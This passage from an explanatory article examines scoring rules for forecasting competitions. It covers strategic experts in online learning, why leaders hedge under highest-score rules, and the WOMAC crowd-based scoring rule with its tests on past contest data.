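With ten experts, this is about 0.30 per round when T = 1,000 and 0.03 when T = 100,000. The corresponding limits on misreporting are 0.06 and 0.006.

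For honest experts, the same calculation without the 8ηT gives 2√(2T ln n), so strategic behaviour multiplies the bound by √5, or about 2.2. This is a much smaller penalty than the factor of about 109 in the one-off contest. But 0.30 per round is worse than the 0.25 that always saying 0.5 guarantees, so the bound becomes informative only after about 1,470 rounds. (With the tighter limit of 3η/4 on misreporting, the bound at T = 1,000 falls to 0.18.)

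As in the one-off contest, the experts' beliefs are fixed from the start. Each expert also treats her rivals' future reports as fixed, so she can't consider that a bold forecast now might lead them to make bold ones later. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that experts would still be nearly honest if rivals could react this way, but they have not proved it.

Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, extended the problem to a learner who follows several experts at once, although their experts look only one round ahead. They add random noise to each expert's total and take the top few. This avoids treating every possible group as a single expert, which would be impractical because there are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 100. Laplace noise keeps reports close to beliefs, as in the one-off contest.

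### Exact honesty and its price

Komiyama and colleagues were the first to combine vanishing regret with exact honesty for experts who look ahead. Like the ELF variant of Freeman and colleagues, their rule holds new lotteries for all past questions in every round, but the points count against the experts who receive them. For each past question, the learner picks one expert uniformly at random and gives her a penalty point with probability

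1/2 + (1 − S)/4

where S is her score on that question. Nobody else can get a point for it. The learner follows the expert with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random, and discards all the points before the next round.

An expert's report affects only her own risk of a penalty point, and she minimizes that risk by being honest. The proof of exact honesty relies on redrawing the points every round. The bound on regret depends on how often the leader changes, which makes it easier to obtain with penalties than with rewards. If the learner kept the old points and added one new lottery per round, a leader could lose her place under penalties only when the lottery picked her, which happens with probability 1/n. Under rewards, she could lose it whenever the lottery picked someone else.

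With n experts and T rounds, where T is at least n, regret grows at most as √(Tn) log T. The authors think the logarithm comes from their method of proof. The factor √n is more serious, since the bound for multiplicative weights has only √(ln n). Ignoring constants and the logarithm of T, a learner with 100 experts would need about 22 times as many rounds as multiplicative weights to reach the same bound on regret per round.

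The extra regret arises because each lottery uses only one expert's score. Komiyama and colleagues proved that with the obvious remedy, a separate lottery for every expert on every question, the rule is no longer exactly truthful, even with two experts and two rounds. The same outcome would affect both experts' lotteries, so an expert would want to do well in the cases where her rival does well too. They conjecture that the minimum regret of any exactly truthful rule is of order √(Tn).

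Their rule also works when the learner sees only the report of the expert she follows, as when an agency pays one forecaster at a time to research a question. The learner randomly selects a fraction (n/T)^(1/3) of the rounds, about 4,600 with ten experts and 100,000 rounds. In those rounds she follows an expert picked uniformly at random, and she holds lotteries only for them. Her regret is at most on the order of T^(2/3) n^(1/3) log T. No earlier rule, even one that allowed small lies, had vanishing regret in this setting with experts who look ahead.

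With honest experts, regret in this setting can be as low as order √(Tn). Mortazavi and colleagues proved that the corresponding rule of Freeman and colleagues can't do better than T^(2/3), although another truthful rule might. Seeing the report of one more randomly chosen expert each round would bring the bound of Komiyama and colleagues back to √(Tn) log T.

### What experts may believe about one another

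Komiyama and colleagues criticise the 2021 guarantee for using a weaker notion of incentive compatibility. It assumes that experts have beliefs about the outcomes but not about how their rivals' reports relate to those outcomes. But an amateur may well expect a meteorologist to give a high probability of rain on days when it rains. The rule proposed by Komiyama and colleagues gives such an amateur an incentive to report honestly, as long as she regards the rounds as independent.

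The criticism is correct about what Frongillo and colleagues proved, but the gap looks easy to close. Their limit on misreporting holds because one question can change anyone's total by at most 1, whatever the meteorologist reports and however her report relates to the weather. According to the 2023 paper, its results should also carry over to experts with such beliefs. The more important difference between the two guarantees is that Frongillo and colleagues' allows small lies and the other allows none.

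Links between rounds are a more serious problem for both. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* suggests that these links matter less in the online setting, because forecasters can update their probabilities after each outcome. It states that the 2021 guarantees still hold if accuracy is judged by the updated probabilities. This works for an expert who looks one round ahead. But Komiyama and colleagues point out that if a rival's early result predicts that rival's later ones, an expert should concentrate on the cases in which the rival will stay competitive.

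The hidden-bias example shows how large the effect can be under multiplicative weights. Suppose there are two experts and 100,000 rounds, and one expert always forecasts 1/4. The other updates her forecasts and cares only about being chosen at the end. If the bias is 3/4, she will be chosen almost regardless of her first forecast. That forecast matters only if the bias is 1/4, so her best first report is close to 1/4, although she believes 1/2. The damage is small in this case because both experts soon know the bias or act as if they did, but the limit of 4η no longer holds.

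## Rules that pick the winner without chance

Most organisers still use the highest-score rule. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics, used it to name the top 2% of its entrants "superforecasters", as Witkowski and colleagues note. Some organisers divide the prize money among several entrants. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, split $30,000 among the best bots in one round of its AI contest, with $9,658 for the winner and $4,477 for the runner-up (christian, 2025, *AI Forecasting Benchmark*). But ELF and the multiplicative weights rule have not been widely adopted, and Srinivasan and colleagues think their reliance on chance is an important reason. Organisers want a rule that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes.

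An organiser who rejects lotteries can keep the highest-score rule and hope that asking many questions makes it harmless, or she can change what she scores forecasts against.

### Do many questions make the highest-score rule safe?

Many people assume that forecasters gain less from lying in longer contests. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a post about platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, states that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. Mary Monroe, Anish Thilagar, Melody Hsu and Frongillo tested the assumption in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. As an example of it, they cite the statistician David Aldous, who wrote in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

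This is unfair to Aldous. He was writing about the expected score, which honesty does maximize, and he says at the end of the same paper that entrants who only want to win should not be truthful. Still, nobody had analysed the highest-score rule for more than one question, so the folk belief was unproven.

### A leader who gains by hedging

Monroe and colleagues consider a contest in which one forecaster knows every true probability and her rivals know none of them. A fair coin toss sets each event's probability to either p or 1 − p, so an honest rival always says 0.5. Asking the opposite question turns one kind of event into the other, so we can assume that the organiser words every question to have the lower probability, say 0.1, and that the rivals don't know this.

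Suppose there is one rival, and the informed forecaster reports r on every question. If a share k of the events happen, she beats the rival when

k(1 − r)² + (1 − k)r² < 1/4

which simplifies to k < (r + 1/2)/2. An honest report of 0.1 wins if fewer than 30% of the events happen, and a report of 0.3 raises the limit to 40%. The last column of the table gives her chance of winning with ten questions, counting a tie as half a win.

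| Report | Wins if fewer than this share happen | Expected lead per question | Standard deviation per question | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 99.3% |
| 0.49 | 49.5% | 0.008 | 0.006 | 99.8% |

Hedging from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces her expected lead by a quarter but halves the effect of luck. If she is sure the rival will report 0.5, she does even better by reporting a number very close to 0.5, which makes her lead tiny but very safe.

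MacKay did something similar in the York football tournament, when he unknowingly moved towards his closest rival's forecasts. He had switched to cautious probabilities to protect his lead, and noticed that his new numbers were almost exactly the bookmakers'. The head of department, who was in second place, had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds all along.

The general proof is geometric. An entrant's reports on m questions form a point in m-dimensional space, and so do the outcomes. Her total quadratic score is m minus the squared distance between the two points, so the entrant nearest the outcomes wins. Suppose the informed forecaster hedges halfway to 0.5, reporting 0.3 in the example. If at most 30% of the events happen, her hedged point is nearer the outcomes than any honest rival's, and she wins. If more than 30% happen, her hedged point is nearer than her honest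 point would have been, so she still wins any contest she would have won by being honest. With enough questions, the differences in distance are large enough that the argument also works when everyone is only roughly honest.

Rough honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing her own strategy. In every equilibrium, at least one entrant sometimes sends reports that differ from her beliefs by at least some minimum distance. In the example, this distance, measured as the square root of the average squared gap, approaches about 0.04 rather than zero as the number of questions grows.

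However, the incentive to hedge is tiny. With 100 questions, an honest leader loses to a rival who always reports 0.5 with a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million, so hedging can gain her no more than that. For true probabilities of 0.1, the proof needs about 2,300 questions, and with that many her risk of losing is below one in 10^150. No real forecaster would hedge for such a small gain. But the highest-score rule also gives the leader hardly any reason to be honest, because she is practically certain to win whether she reports 0.1 or 0.3.

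In a short contest, both informed and uninformed forecasters may extremize. Suppose there is a single question with a true probability of 0.1, and the informed forecaster has one uninformed rival. In equilibrium, she reports 0 and the rival reports 0 or 1 at random, and she wins 70% of the time. Against ten such rivals she wins only 16% of the time, because about half of them also report 0 and share her chance of winning. Nobody has worked out the equilibrium for long contests. In numerical experiments with very many questions, Monroe and her coauthors found no way for the uninformed rivals to gain by extremizing, and they conjecture that there is none.

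### Two evenly matched forecasters

The same paper gives conditions under which two entrants report close to their beliefs. With her reports fixed on every question but one, an entrant still does not know what her lead on those questions will be. If that lead could fall anywhere within a wide range, her chance of winning is nearly linear in her score on the remaining question, because the chance varies smoothly with her total score and one question changes that total only slightly. The small η in the multiplicative weights rule has the same effect.

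Suppose that this piece of the curve has slope β and departs from a straight line by at most u. Misreporting by g lowers her expected score by g², which costs her βg² in her chance of winning. The bend in the curve can give back at most 2u, so a misreport can pay only if

g ≤ √(2u/β)

With m questions, her lead typically varies by order √m. The slope is then of order 1/√m and the bend of order 1/m, so g shrinks roughly as m^(−1/4), and an organiser would need about 16 times as many questions to halve the limit.

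The constants printed in the extended version of the paper are so large that the limit falls below 1, the largest possible gap between a report and a belief, only after about 27 million questions. They probably reflect the method of proof more than the behavior of forecasters. If a forecaster's lead on the other questions is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, her best report lies within 0.008 of her belief. If she expects to be one standard deviation ahead or behind, the limit is 0.125, and it shrinks as 1/√m.

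The conditions are a more serious restriction. The standard deviation of the lead must be at least 4 points, and each entrant must think that her chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. Two forecasters whose reports typically differ by 0.2 need about 400 questions to reach the required standard deviation. But if one of them is better by 0.01 per question and both know it, she is expected to be 4 points ahead after 400 questions and wins about 84% of the time, which is above the upper limit. The problem is worse in longer contests, because the expected lead grows with the number of questions, m, while the standard deviation grows only with √m. The theorem therefore suits forecasters who are almost equally good, or who at least believe they are.

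### Why a larger field still extremizes

When there are many good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others to win. Among 100 equally skilled entrants whose scores vary independently, the best of an entrant's 99 rivals typically finishes about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Each entrant therefore has a reason to extremize, just as she would if she were far behind.

Monroe and colleagues expect this to be usual in real contests, since one forecaster is rarely far ahead of everyone else. They cite a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten and the ambiguous case of the 2017 Kaggle winner as support, but they have no proof for more than two entrants.

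One of their two pieces of advice to organisers is to reveal less on the leaderboard, so that entrants are less sure how far ahead or behind they are. This is easy to do and fits MacKay's experience, but it does not help when entrants already know how good their rivals are.

Their other suggestion is to drop the low scorers and pick the winner from the rest with the multiplicative weights rule. They think this version could use a larger η than the 2021 paper recommends, which would give the best forecaster a better chance of winning. They do not analyse it. Its obvious weakness is that an entrant who expects to finish just below the cut-off has a reason to gamble on getting above it, much as she would gamble for first place under the highest-score rule.

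### Does the best forecaster still win?

An organiser who only wants to find a good forecaster may not mind some dishonesty. Monroe and her coauthors conjecture that the highest-score rule still picks the best forecaster with probability 1 − δ once the number of questions is of order ln(n/δ)/ε², as it would if everyone were honest. If they are right, the organiser would lose accurate forecasts to strategic behaviour but still get a good winner. However, they conjecture this only for at least one equilibrium, and entrants might end up in another. They also concede that the outcome may be worse if time spent on strategy makes the forecasts themselves less accurate.

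Even if every entrant reported honestly, the most accurate one might not win a contest of ordinary length. Aldous simulated honest contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions, in which the entrants' root-mean-square errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best forecasters never won.

The reason is easiest to see when every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster then always scores 75 points out of 100. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects 74 points, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a large field, some of these weaker forecasters will err toward the actual outcomes often enough to score higher. Having several perfect forecasters does not make it more likely that one of them wins, because they all make the same forecasts and get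 the same score.

The result is less alarming on the measure of accuracy that Frongillo and colleagues use. The 100th entrant has a typical error of 0.1, so her accuracy is 0.99, only 0.01 below a perfect forecaster's. The effect also weakens when nobody is close to perfect. With errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters were more likely to win, although the winners were still less concentrated among the best than one might expect. Aldous points out that his model treats the entrants' errors as independent, while real forecasters who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction.

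### Scoring against the crowd

Srinivasan and colleagues, who include Frongillo's coauthor Thilagar, attribute both the dishonesty and the lucky winners to the randomness of yes/no outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who said 0.06 scores very badly even though her forecast was excellent. Their rule, WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), compares her forecast with a combination of her rivals' forecasts instead of with the outcome. If that combination is 0.04, she scores very well.

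For each entrant and each question, the rule works as follows:

1. Set aside the entrant's own forecasts and everything about that question.
2. Using the other questions, find the way of combining her rivals' forecasts that best fits the outcomes.
3. Apply the same combination to the rivals' forecasts on the question that was set aside. The result is her reference value.
4. Take the squared distance between her forecast and the reference value.

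The entrant with the smallest total distance wins. Most contests have more entrants than questions, which makes it hard to fit a separate weight for each rival. The authors therefore prefer a simpler version in which the reference value is the unweighted average of the most accurate rivals, such as the top 5%.

This approach helps Alice, whose honest forecast of 0.5 could not win under the highest-score rule. If each forecaster's reference value is the average of the other two forecasts, Alice's is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which equals her forecast. Bob's reference value is 0.3 and Charlie's is 0.7, so each of their forecasts is off by 0.6, and Alice wins whatever the outcome.

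But if Bob knows what the others will report, he can win by using that knowledge instead of his belief about the event. Although he believes 0.9, he reports 0.3, which matches his reference value exactly. His report lowers Alice's reference value to 0.2 and Charlie's to 0.4, so they both miss by 0.3.

The authors consider this problem unlikely in practice because WOMAC selects rivals for their accuracy on real outcomes, which takes more than one question. Over many questions, an entrant who tries to guess what the most accurate forecasters will say is usually also trying to guess the truth.

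This defence fails when one entrant knows something that the others do not. If the informed forecaster from the earlier example faces 100 rivals who always say 0.5, and each entrant's reference value is the average forecast of their five most accurate rivals, then her reference value is always 0.5. On a question with a true probability of 0.1, her honest forecast is 0.4 away from it. For each of the others, the five most accurate rivals are the informed forecaster and four people who say 0.5, so their reference value is 0.42, only 0.08 from their forecast. The informed forecaster therefore finishes last, and she can tie with the others only by saying 0.5 herself. Under the highest-score rule, she would almost certainly have won a long contest.

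### What the theorems cover

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in an ideal contest whose organiser knows the true probabilities and scores forecasts directly against them, meaning that each entrant does best by being honest if the others are honest too. The theorem assumes that the questions are independent and similar, that entrants' errors are independent, and that forecasts scatter symmetrically around the truth. It also assumes that each entrant thinks the truth is more likely to lie near her own estimate than further away. Normally distributed errors fit these assumptions if entrants have no prior leaning towards particular values. Errors cannot scatter symmetrically around a probability close to 0 or 1, so yes/no events require working with log odds, which can take any value.

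An entrant has the best chance of winning if she reports honestly, because the closer of any two reports to her belief gives her the better chance. For every possible truth that favours the further report, there is a mirror-image truth that favours the closer one by exactly as much, and she considers the mirror image more likely.

This does not prove that WOMAC itself is truthful, because the organiser of a real contest does not know the true probabilities, and WOMAC's reference values depend on what the entrants report. The authors acknowledge that the rule's complexity makes its incentives hard to analyse directly. The impossibility theorem of Witkowski and colleagues also applies to WOMAC, so it cannot always make honesty strictly best.

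Another theorem shows that the best forecaster is more likely to win when the reference value is a less noisy estimate of the truth. It assumes that all entrants share one reference value, whose errors are unrelated to their forecasts. Under WOMAC, each entrant has her own reference value, made up of her rivals' forecasts, so the theorem is a good reason to try the rule but does not guarantee that it works.

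### Tests on past contests

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two sets of yes/no forecasts. The first came from the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, where 1,683 people had answered all 50 questions. The second came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA. This set had 58 questions and 304 forecasters after they removed questions with few answers and then people who had skipped more than half of the rest. They filled in the remaining missing forecasts with the average of the outcomes.

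They drew 150 random samples of each size from 5 to 40 questions, in steps of 5, and ranked the forecasters on each sample by WOMAC and by the ordinary quadratic score. They then checked how well each score predicted the same forecasters' quadratic scores on ten other questions.

WOMAC predicted later performance better on both datasets, though its advantage was smaller on the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The paper shows the correlations only in graphs. On the Astral Codex Ten data, the advantage shrank as the samples grew, as expected, because luck matters less over more questions. Averaging the top 5% of rivals came closest to the outcomes, but the results were similar with other cut-offs, and with 100 entrants instead of all 1,683.

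These results are good evidence that WOMAC removes some of the luck from short contests. But a correlation across all entrants depends heavily on separating poor forecasters from average ones, while a contest with one prize has to identify the best. A rule that rewards agreement with good forecasters could separate poor from average forecasters well and still miss the rare person who knows more than the good forecasters.

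The authors acknowledge that the tests also cannot show how people would behave under WOMAC, because the entrants made their forecasts under other rules. No competition appears to have adopted WOMAC yet.
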